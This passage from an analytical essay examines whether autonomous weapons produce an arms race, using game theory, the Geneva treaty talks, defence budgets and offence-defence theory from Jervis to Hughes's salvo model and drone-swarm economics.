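| **State deploys** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

If deploying alone is worth 4 to a state, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by deploying whatever its rival does, so both deploy and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither deployed.

If the payoff from deploying alone is 2.5, a state that is certain its rival will hold back should hold back too. The payoff might be this low because the weapons cause accidents and offend allies, and because a restrained rival was not much of a threat. But a state that expects its rival to deploy should still deploy. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from deployment, so restraint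 is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

The threshold rises quickly as deploying alone becomes more attractive. If deploying alone were worth 2.9, a state would have to be 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. Each state also has to consider how sure its rival is that it will hold back. A government that believes its rival does not want to deploy should still deploy if it thinks the rival is only half convinced that the government will hold back, because a rival with that much doubt will deploy to protect itself.

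The two governments need someone to enforce an agreement in the first game but only need good information about each other in the second, which sounds like a much easier problem.

### Why the information is hard to get

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) explains why limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and Sauer had already warned that autonomy might come down to a software switch. Inspectors used to count missiles and measure silos, but counting drones would not show how they choose targets. No state would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

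Scharre told 80,000 Hours that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. A state that reveals enough about its systems to prove it is keeping its word may also reveal how to defeat them. He added that some promises need no proof. The United States gave up biological weapons even though others might cheat, because it did not want them anyway. In the game, such a state does better by not deploying, whatever its rival does.

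The problem gets worse with more players. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large state programme, whereas the parts for autonomous weapons come from civilian industry, and software is easy to copy or steal. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing armed drones could build a crude autonomous weapon, and they counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001. Suppose a state faces ten possible deployers, is 95 per cent sure that each will hold back, and takes their decisions to be independent. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 60 per cent. If one deployer is enough to make restraint a mistake, the state should deploy in the second game, despite its confidence in each of the ten.

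Altmann and Sauer would therefore check how states had used their weapons instead of inspecting the weapons beforehand. Under a treaty requiring human control, states would fit relevant weapons with a "glass box" that securely records the sensor data and every command passing between the weapon and its operators. If someone suspected an illegal attack, the accused state would hand the encrypted records to an international organisation, which would check whether a person had decided to attack that target.

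This idea is sensible but has gaps. A state could keep some weapons without boxes, claim that a box burned with the drone, or refuse to hand anything over during a war. The records could also show that an operator pressed a button without showing whether the operator had time to think, which was the problem with the sailor supervising the Phalanx. Investigators in Ukraine learned a lot from Russian wreckage without any treaty, but a state that expected others to examine its wrecks would presumably encrypt the computer and perhaps fit a dummy antenna.

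Even slow and partial detection would help, because it changes the payoffs. In the harsher game, deploying alone has a payoff of 4. If the rival finds out and follows after a quarter of the period that matters, the cheat gets 4 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, which averages 2.5. The state that trusted it averages 1.75 instead of 1. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is more than one-third. States that had already written and tested the software could follow especially fast, so although the switch makes cheating easy to hide, a cheat's lead would be short once somebody noticed.

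### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. They last added one in 2003. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block them.

A treaty looked possible in October 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

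The conference that had to decide ended on 21 November. Its mandate kept Schialer's two years but dropped his protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to work out "an international instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called the mandate a "significant step forward". A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

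The majority for binding rules is smaller than the October vote suggests, because the resolution referred only to "an instrument". *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, is probably a better guide, though Jurist describes some of the 98 as merely open to negotiating such an instrument.

The American and Russian votes do not prove that both governments want to deploy. A government that gets 4 from deploying alone would certainly oppose a treaty, but one that gets 2.5 and expects others to cheat might oppose it too, because a treaty would bind it without making its rivals' software any easier to see. The reasons the two governments gave do not establish which kind of government either one is. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, and it had earlier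 insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's position is a little closer to what the first kind of government would say than the second.

China was not among the five states that voted no. The United States most needs assurance about China, so China's acceptance of a text could matter more to it than the size of the majority in favour. The text would still need some way of checking that China complied.

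### Programmes and budgets

The evidence that the United States is reacting to China is quite direct. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and gave China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people as the reason. By most accounts the programme had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. A government may therefore talk as if it is in a race without procuring weapons any faster than usual.

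The tone has since become more urgent. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes the Pentagon's "AI First" strategy of January 2026, which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, promoted with advice to "accelerate like hell". President Trump has also said he is creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force.

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own line in its 2026 budget request, asking for $13.4 billion, or about 1.4 per cent of the roughly $960 billion total. The $13.4 billion includes remotely piloted aircraft, so it overstates spending on strictly autonomous weapons. It also predates "AI First" and probably understates the current effort. In January 2026 Trump called for a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. If Congress approved the full amount, the United States would roughly reach Wilmes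 and van Waas's five-year threshold in a single year, though much of the money would go to ships and missile defence.

China does not publish a figure for spending on autonomous weapons. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, as it had in each of the two previous years. Five years of growth at that rate would total 42 per cent, a little under the threshold. Outside estimates of China's actual defence spending are higher, but they do not show how much goes on autonomy. Chinese forces paraded uncrewed aircraft and large undersea drones through Beijing in September 2025. The parade shows that China has such machines and wants others to know it, but not how the machines choose targets or whether China would have bought fewer if the United States had done the same.

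Russia and Ukraine come closest to meeting the definition of an arms race. Russia's military spending rose by more than a third in 2024. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before. Their reactions to each other are easy to follow, because each new jammer has led the other side to try a new way round it, such as guiding drones by fibre-optic cable or machine vision.

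But Russia and Ukraine are at war, and the arms-race models describe states that are not. In Richardson's equations, arms accumulate and frighten the rival, whereas most of Ukraine's drones are gone within weeks and the army buys more to replace them. Nearly all of these drones also have human pilots. The two countries are racing to produce drones, and autonomy is so far a small part of that. Even this race shows some of what Richardson called fatigue, the tendency of the expense of arms to slow a build-up, since Russia budgeted slightly less for defence in 2026 than in 2025.

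### A competition in adoption

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, which he defined as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. The Pentagon did not know how much of its budget went to AI, so Bloomberg had analysed the budget a couple of years earlier and put the share at about 1 per cent. Senior officials called AI their top priority, but Scharre concluded from the budget that their top priority was the F-35 fighter.

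He calls it a competition in adoption instead. American and Chinese forces will have access to roughly the same technology, and a lead of six to twelve months for one country's laboratories means little if its armed forces are five or ten years behind them. The advantage goes to the side that first works out how to use the technology, and doing so takes experiments and reorganisation more than money. This argument is close to Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread, and Replicator's missed target fits it well.

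Scharre is right that the 1 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the speeches. The $13.4 billion for 2026 gives a similar share, although it counts autonomous and remotely piloted systems, whereas Bloomberg counted AI. But a share of the budget is weak evidence about a race, because the definition concerns how fast spending grows and why. If spending on autonomy started at 1 per cent of the defence budget and doubled every year for three years, it would reach 8 per cent of the original budget. That would be an abnormal pace, but if other spending stayed the same, total defence spending would rise by only 7 per cent, and a test like Wilmes and van Waas's would miss it.

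Autonomy can also be very cheap. Putting a $300 computer into each of 100,000 drones would cost $30 million, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the American request for 2026. Writing and testing the software would cost much more, but a state pays for that once and can then copy the software for almost nothing. A race to make existing drones autonomous might therefore not show up in the budget, whereas a naval race had to because battleships were so expensive.

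For the United States and China, "competition in adoption" still describes the evidence up to 2026 better than "arms race" does. They are rivals, and the Americans at least say that they are reacting to China, but the evidence does not show both sides deploying these weapons at an abnormal pace. Large American increases in 2027, followed by a visible Chinese response, would be good reason to change that judgement.

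In the same interview Scharre worried about a different race, an "arms race in speed", in which each side has to decide faster because the other does, even if neither is comfortable with it. He liked the idea of a speed limit on warfare, which he had heard others propose, but did not know how it would work. An army could speed up without buying anything new, by changing its orders and updating its software to cut the time it allows for human approval from a minute to a second. Its rival might find out only when the two forces met.

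## What the offence-defence balance measures

Offence-defence theory partly explains why rival states sometimes arm against each other for decades without fighting and sometimes go to war within weeks over a single murder. According to the theory, arms races and wars are more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders believe it is.

Most versions of offence-defence theory go back to Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis agreed with realists that anarchy makes states fear each other, but asked why they often get along anyway. He argued that the security dilemma is worse at some times than at others. A state that arms itself frightens its neighbours less if defending is easier than attacking, and need hardly frighten them at all if it can buy weapons useful only for defence.

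### Cost and timing

People who say that "the offence has the advantage" may be answering either of two questions, which Jervis separated:

- How much does a state have to spend on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack it?
- With the forces that both sides already have, is it better to attack or to wait for the other side's attack?

The question about cost matters most for arms races. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's forces for 50 cents. If one state adds $1 billion of forces, its rival responds with $500 million, the first state offsets that with $250 million, and so on. The responses shrink and total about $1 billion. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, each response is bigger than the one before and spending keeps growing. The cost of offsetting a dollar corresponds to *k/a* in Richardson's equations, the amount by which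 one state's arms eventually rise for each unit its rival adds.

Whether it is better to strike first or wait matters most in crises. If armies do much better by striking first, a government that expects war has a reason to start it, even if it would prefer peace. Jervis quotes Bismarck's remark that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. If armies do better by waiting, a frightened government can prepare its defences, and its neighbour can do the same, without either alarming the other.

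### The balance as a ratio

Jervis did not propose a unit of measurement. Twenty years later, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose a state has $20 billion of forces on its border, and an attacker would need $60 billion of forces to break through and take the land behind them. The ratio is 3. A neighbour with the same budget cannot conquer this state, but a neighbour with four times the budget can, so a high ratio does not make a small country safe from a much larger one. Now suppose a new weapon cuts the amount the attacker needs to $30 billion. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the defender would need $40 billion of forces to be as safe as it was with $20 billion.

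Strictly speaking, even 1.5 favours the defender. Van Evera (1998) points out in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that conquering is almost never easier than defending. When he calls a period "offense dominant", he means only that conquest was easier than usual.

The ratio also helps explain why the answers about cost and timing often go together. Take two states with equal forces, and suppose a surprise attack would destroy half of the victim's. The attacker would then have a two-to-one advantage, which is enough to conquer if the ratio is 1.5 but not if it is 3. Van Evera uses a similar example to argue that striking first is more tempting when conquest is easy. But if the surprise attack destroyed four-fifths of the victim's forces, the attacker would have a five-to-one advantage and could win even at a ratio of 3. The case for striking first therefore depends on how much the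 strike would destroy as well as on the ratio.

In June 1967 Egypt kept most of its air force parked in the open, and Israel destroyed around 300 aircraft on the first day of the war, nearly all of them on the ground. Striking first gave Israel a very large advantage, even though relative costs already favoured the defender. A concrete shelter costs far less than the jet inside it, but Egypt had not yet spent the money to protect its aircraft this way. It built a great many shelters after the war.

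The two answers also differ for nuclear weapons, but in the opposite way. No affordable defence can protect cities against a large missile attack, but striking first gains nothing if the victim can still retaliate from submarines. Jervis therefore counted a world of secure nuclear forces as equivalent to one in which defence has the advantage. He was considering the cost of keeping a force that can retaliate, and he estimated that deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than 1 per cent of its national output. If he had considered the cost of protecting cities instead, he would have concluded that offence has the advantage.

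### Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones

Jervis's other variable is whether a state's forces reveal what it plans to do with them. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who worked on disarmament between the world wars, thought they could not. He said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

Jervis thought this went too far. Defending means keeping the enemy out, so a weapon that can do that but cannot enter the enemy's land is purely defensive. Forts and fixed guns are examples. So is Russia's broad railway gauge, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

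Weapons that move are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, even though such missiles look defensive because they have to wait for aircraft to come. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France would no longer be able to march into Germany.

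For such cases Jervis suggested asking whether each side would still want the weapon if the other side did without it. France could have used its tanks in 1940 to cut off the German advance, but it would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany needed tanks whatever France had, because they offered the only chance of breaking the French line. By this test the tank was mainly an attacker's weapon.

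If states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, and all states get some warning when a neighbour starts buying the means to invade. They can also agree to ban the weapons that attackers need most. But a state can never be certain of another's intentions from its weapons. A peaceful state may want offensive weapons to retake lost land, to help an ally, or because defending itself any other way costs too much.

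Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| Advantage | Can states tell offensive from defensive forces? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors |
| Defence | No | A security dilemma, but a mild one that states can usually manage |
| Offence | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with warning |
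| Defence | Yes | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the mild security dilemma, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. He thought Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, but claimed that it would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that, for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, nobody could have told offensive forces in Europe from defensive ones. Leaders who understood their weapons would probably have faced a mild security dilemma instead, which would still have been a great improvement.

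### What leaders believed in 1914

Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71 had been quick and decisive, and most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. They secured allies in advance because they thought there would be no time to find any later, and they reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. By 1914 all the continental great powers had plans for an early offensive. In the July crisis both sides believed whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew the other believed it.

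The fighting in 1914 disproved the belief that attackers had the advantage. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone, many of them in attacks on German troops armed with machine guns and modern artillery. By the end of the year, trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea. Jervis wrote that if the two sides had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither would have frightened the other by doing so.

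Jervis's best evidence that these beliefs mattered comes from the navies. Naval leaders knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it very hard to attack a fleet in port, so when war began each navy prepared to defend itself. The navies served the same governments in the same crisis as the armies, but felt none of the pressure to strike first that drove the armies. The comparison isn't perfect, because the German fleet was smaller than the British one and so had another reason to be cautious.

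Strong defences that an army can build quickly also help an attacker hold land it has taken. Germany overran most of Belgium and part of northern France in the first weeks of the First World War, dug in, and held much of that territory for four years.

German leaders may also have understood the risks of war better than the standard account suggests. Jervis notes that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared the consequences of war, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had warned the Kaiser years earlier to expect a long struggle. In *War and the Engineers*, the political scientist Keir Lieber challenges common beliefs about the war using newer histories based on archives that had only recently become available. If German leaders chose war while expecting it to be long and terrible, a mistaken faith in the offensive explains less of their decision.

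### Van Evera's tests

Van Evera lists ten ways easy conquest can lead to war. It rewards surprise attacks, makes small gains of territory more valuable and gives declining states a reason to fight before they get weaker. It also encourages governments to keep secrets, break agreements and present rivals with a *fait accompli*. He tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States.

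For Europe, he scored each period by whether conditions favoured aggressors or defenders, and by what leaders thought at the time:

| Period | Actual balance favoured | Leaders thought it favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
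| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the actual balance and very tightly with the perceived balance. He considers this a fairly strong test of the theory, because he knows of no other theory that explains why war in Europe rose and fell when it did.

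The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it seems. The actual and perceived balances differ in only one of the eight periods, 1890–1918, so the finding that beliefs matter more than reality depends on how one interprets the origins of a single war. Van Evera also estimated the scores himself, knowing when the wars had happened. The balance he scored includes diplomacy, so his table does not test whether weapons cause wars. For example, he rated the military side of 1856–71 as mixed, but counted the period as favouring aggressors because Britain and Russia were unwilling to stop them.

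Van Evera considers his other two tests, ancient China and the United States, weaker. In China, mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines made conquest easier between 722 and 221 BCE, and war became far more frequent and brutal. He admits that too little is known about the period to rule out other causes. He also cites the fall in the number of Chinese states, from two hundred to one, as a measure of how strong the offence had become, which is nearly circular because war caused that fall. The United States, protected by two oceans, has fought other great powers three times, against an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. But it is also a democracy that shares no border with a great power, and either fact might explain the difference.

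In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) examined a longer stretch of European history and found only mixed support for the theory. He also questioned its logic, arguing that leaders might be more careful when conquest is easy because losing a war could cost them their country. Van Evera accepts this reasoning but replies that hardly any leaders on record have argued that way.

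*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates the theory further with a formal model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when the defence has a large advantage, as Jervis would expect, but worst off when the balance is somewhere in the middle, rather than when attacking is easiest. If that is right, a modest shift towards the defence could leave states worse off.

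### Too many meanings

The political scientist Jack Levy complained in 1984 that writers used "the offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things, including how easy it is to take territory, what particular weapons are good for, how many troops an attacker needs and whether striking first brings an advantage. One of these can favour offence while another favours defence, as happened with Egypt's air force, and a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can switch between them.

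Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article partly to answer this criticism, and their ratio gives the term one meaning. But the ratio addresses only the question about cost, and not all theorists have adopted it. In the same year, Van Evera still counted alliances as part of the balance.

Writers still disagree about whether railways favour the attacker or the defender. Many assume that greater mobility helps the attacker, and in 1903 Arthur Balfour, then the British prime minister, took comfort from Afghanistan's lack of railways because it would slow a Russian advance towards India. Van Evera, however, counts the railways of the 1850s and 1860s as a help to defenders. Both views can be right, because a railway carries an army quickly to the border, but beyond it the defenders can tear up the track while using their own lines to bring in reserves. The effect also depends on whether the railway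 runs towards a weakly defended frontier or serves a country with a large army.

### Technology, skill and ambition

Lieber objects that technology has rarely decided whether war broke out. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, he studied railways, the new artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He disputes the usual view that some of these inventions favoured attackers and others defenders, and he doubts that leaders went to war because of them.

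In the case of the German tank, the ambition came first and the offensive weapon followed. Hitler wanted to overturn the settlement of 1919, and his army looked for a way to do it. Germany did not become aggressive because tanks had made conquest easy. Jervis similarly argues that the Germans were not content and so put money and thought into escaping a stalemate that favoured the defence.

A defender of the theory can reply that technology was never meant to be the only cause of war, and that a discontented state still has to decide whether an attack would work. Germany did not attack in the west in the autumn of 1939, but it did in May 1940, after its generals had found a plan they believed in. This suggests that the balance affects when and how an aggressor attacks more than whether a state becomes an aggressor.

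Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military operations, argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than its equipment. In *Military Power* (2004) he compares two battles that went against the usual expectations. In March 1918, after more than three years of stalemate, German infantry broke through the British line in France and advanced up to 65 kilometres with almost no tanks. They used a short, intense bombardment and moved in small groups that went around strongpoints. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions, supported by huge numbers of bombers, attacked German positions near Caen in Operation Goodwood. The Germans had defences in depth, with reserves behind them. The British gained roughly ten kilometres and lost hundreds of tanks.

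Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. The ratio then describes what weapons and terrain make possible and excludes differences in skill. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it makes the ratio much less useful for predicting a war between real armies, some of which are badly trained. Biddle wanted to repair the theory, and his version includes how armies actually fight.

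### Competition whatever the balance

In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, the structural realist Sebastian Rosato (2026) rejects offence-defence theory's main claim, that states can relax when defence is easy. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He finds that the historical record from 1871 to 1990 supports this view better than it supports offence-defence theory.

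The Cold War is Rosato's best case. By Van Evera's own scoring, nuclear weapons made the superpowers almost impossible to conquer, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads and fought over influence in distant, poor countries. Van Evera concedes that they competed much harder than they needed to, and he blames leaders who were slow to grasp what nuclear weapons had changed. His explanation requires leaders to have misunderstood this for forty years, and Rosato's is simpler.

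The naval treaties of the 1920s are a better case for Jervis. In 1922 Japan accepted a fleet of large warships three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Each navy was then strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to attack the other's. Rosato could fairly reply that the rivals kept competing in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and that Japan abandoned the system in the 1930s. Even so, both governments gave up battleships they could have built for more than a decade.

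The two sides are also explaining somewhat different things, since Rosato's claim is about competition and Van Evera's is mostly about war. The Cold War superpowers competed fiercely without fighting each other directly. The record since 1945 fits the view that great powers compete whatever the balance, and that a strong defence or a secure deterrent makes the competition less likely to end in war.

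### Claims that name a mission

Given these objections, speaking of a single balance for a whole era makes little sense, but analysts can still usefully ask how much a particular mission against a particular opponent would cost a given attacker.

Early analyses of the October 1973 war concluded that new missiles had restored the defence's advantage, because a missile costing $20,000 could destroy a tank costing $500,000. At those prices a defender could fire 24 missiles at each tank and still spend less than the attacker. Jervis reports that later studies cast doubt on this conclusion, and the course of the war suggests why. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October and held a strip of land on the far bank, where they used missiles to repel Israeli tanks two days later. On 14 October Egyptian forces sent tanks further into Sinai, beyond the cover of most of their anti-aircraft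 missiles, and lost about 250 vehicles in a day.

The armies, the weapons and the desert were the same in both battles. An analyst can check the claim that Egyptian infantry could hold a shallow strip beside the canal against Israeli tanks, for less than the tanks cost, but "missiles favour the defence" is too vague to check against the two battles. "Drones favour the attacker" needs to be made just as specific before anyone can say whether it is true.

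## Whether machine-speed weapons favour attack or defence

Autonomy can go into almost any weapon, including both the gun that protects a ship and the missile that attacks it. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, therefore thinks autonomy's effect on the balance depends on which uses turn out to matter most. He notes that most autonomous weapons so far protect something. These include mines, guns like the Phalanx, and systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank. The main exceptions are loitering munitions, which circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it. But a weapon that protects a tank can still help an invasion if the tank is leading the attack.

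Speed, numbers and surprise don't all help the same side. People often combine them when they argue that fast weapons favour the attacker because a swarm could overwhelm an army before its commanders understood what was happening.

### Who is short of time

An attacker chooses when and where to strike, so it can plan for weeks. A defender may have only seconds to respond after its sensors detect the attack. Faster decisions therefore usually help the defender more, at least at the start.

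Suppose a ship detects missiles 30 seconds before they arrive and can deal with only one at a time. Aiming and firing take 5 seconds per missile, so the ship can stop six. If a person also needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, it can stop only two. Without the approval step, the attacker therefore has to fire seven missiles to get one through, instead of three. The attacker gains nothing similar from faster decisions, because its officers picked the ship as a target long before the launch.

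Faster interception helps defenders only up to a point. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, a 2022 simulation of ships defending each other, found that fewer missiles got through as the ships intercepted faster, but that the ships did not need to exceed a critical rate. For example, if an enemy can fire only four missiles at a time, a ship that can already stop six would be no safer if it could stop twelve.

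Attackers are sometimes short of time too. A mobile missile launcher may come out of a forest, fire and drive away within ten minutes, and a drone that has to send pictures home and wait for approval may miss it. Speed also helps an attacker that has just broken through a defensive line, because it has to advance before the defender's reserves arrive. In May 1940 German tanks crossed the Meuse and reached the Channel a week later, partly because French commanders reacted too slowly. Fast decisions can therefore help a defender stop an initial attack, but can also help an attacker exploit a breakthrough.

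Automation may help cyber defenders more than attackers. *Deception and Detection*, an article in International Security, argues this on the grounds that attacks depend on creative deception.

### Hughes's salvo model

A defender that stops most of an attack can still lose everything. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, built a simple model that explains why. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, considered two fleets that fire missiles at each other in salvos, meaning many at once. If fleet A fires at fleet B, then in slightly simplified notation

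*B's losses = (mA − dB) / h*

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of ships in each fleet. Each ship in A fires *m* well-aimed missiles, each ship in B shoots down *d* of them, and *h* is the number of hits that puts one of B's ships out of action. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed *B*. Hughes counted ships put out of action rather than ships sunk because sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits, and a ship that cannot fight is no longer a threat.

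Suppose fleets A and B each have 10 ships, each ship can fire 3 missiles and intercept 2, and one hit disables a ship. If A fires first, 30 − 20 = 10 missiles get through and disable all of B's ships before they can fire back. If each ship can intercept 3 missiles instead, 30 − 30 = 0 get through and B still has its whole fleet.

In that example, the defence improved by half. With bigger salvos, a much smaller improvement has the same effect. If each ship fires 20 missiles and intercepts 19, the attacker again scores 10 hits and disables the whole fleet. One more interception per ship, an improvement of about 5 per cent, saves every ship. A slightly larger salvo would reverse the result, because 210 missiles against a fleet that can stop 200 also score 10 hits. When the number of missiles fired and the number the fleet can stop are both large and nearly equal, a small change in either can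 decide the battle.

Hughes concluded that the risk of such unstable results grows as firepower increases relative to a force's ability to survive. Tougher ships reduce this risk. If it took two hits to disable a ship in the original example, B would lose only five ships. But modern warships have little armour, and small drones have none. Hughes also found that having more ships was consistently the greatest advantage. To match an opponent with twice as many ships, a fleet needs each of its ships to have twice the striking power, defensive firepower and staying power. This finding favours forces that plan to use large numbers of cheap drones.

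The model assumes that the missiles that get through are spread evenly among the ships. If ten missiles picked among ten ships at random, some would hit the same ship, and on average only about six and a half ships would be hit. A swarm that coordinated its targets could come much closer to ten. Coordination would also help the defender, since sending two interceptors after the same missile can leave another missile unopposed.

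Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* adds randomness to Hughes's equations and shows that the average number of surviving ships can be a highly misleading guide to the likely outcome. For example, a fleet that can stop 30 missiles on average will sometimes let a few through.

Good interception also makes firing first less important. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) gives an example in which four ships fire 16 missiles at a fleet whose ships can each intercept two. Against five ships, the four do much better by firing first than at the same time as the enemy. Against eight ships, the order makes no difference, because the eight can intercept all 16 missiles.

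Neither side can easily know its numbers in advance. Hughes described a test in which two simple combat models reproduced historical naval battles well if the analyst already knew which ships had fought, how often they had hit and who had been surprised. Without that information, Hughes thought, no model could predict a battle, however detailed it was. His basic equations also leave out weapon range and finding the enemy. They help explain why a small change might decide a battle, but they can't show which side would win a war between real swarms.

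### Swarms and cheap interceptors

A swarm attacks by sending more drones than the defender can stop. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates 2,066 attackers against 200 defenders guarding a single valuable target, then varies the number of defenders. The defence changes sharply from failure to success at a critical number of defenders. That number depends on how effective the weapons are and on how the model calculates losses, so a real defender might not learn that it had too few until it was attacked.

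Cheap drones help attackers most when the defender has only expensive weapons. Outside estimates put the cost of Russia's long-range Shahed drones at very roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, while the newest American Patriot missiles cost about $4 million each. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports one month's total. Using one Patriot missile for each of those drones would have cost about $19 billion, and the manufacturer makes only several hundred of the missiles a year.

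Ukraine counters attack drones with interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that ram an incoming drone or explode beside it. Reported prices are mostly between $2,000 and $5,000. An interceptor can be cheaper than its target because it flies tens of kilometres instead of a thousand and needs only a small explosive charge. Kallenborn similarly expected defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper because they need less mobility and can be built for terrain their owner knows.

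The defender still needs its interceptors in the right place. Suppose an attacking drone costs $35,000, an interceptor costs $3,500, and stopping one drone takes two interceptors. Stopping 100 drones costs the defender $700,000, a fifth of what the attacker spent. But the attacker may be able to send all 100 drones to any one of ten cities. If the interceptors cannot move between cities in time, the defender has to buy enough for all ten, which costs $7 million, twice what the attacker spent.

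The interceptors in the other nine cities are still there the next night, while the attacker's drones are gone. If the attacker sends 100 more, the defender again must replace only $700,000 worth of interceptors. At these prices, the attacker has the cost advantage in a single surprise raid, but the defender has it in a long campaign.

### When both sides buy more

As drones get cheaper, both sides will probably buy more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that equal increases often favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

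Their clearest example is a land invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, and no more than 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight for each side at any one of them. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at a crossing it attacks. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few crossings as it can. Their formula then gives these results for armies of equal size:

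| Soldiers in each army | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops against a thin defence, and doubling both armies lets more soldiers through. As the armies keep growing, the defender covers more of the border until the attacker has no weak places left to exploit.

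This only works if the defender can fill every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can do so against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many in the air at once would get in each other's way. In a standard model they cite, the expected number of hits is

*QA(1 − P)^(D/A)*

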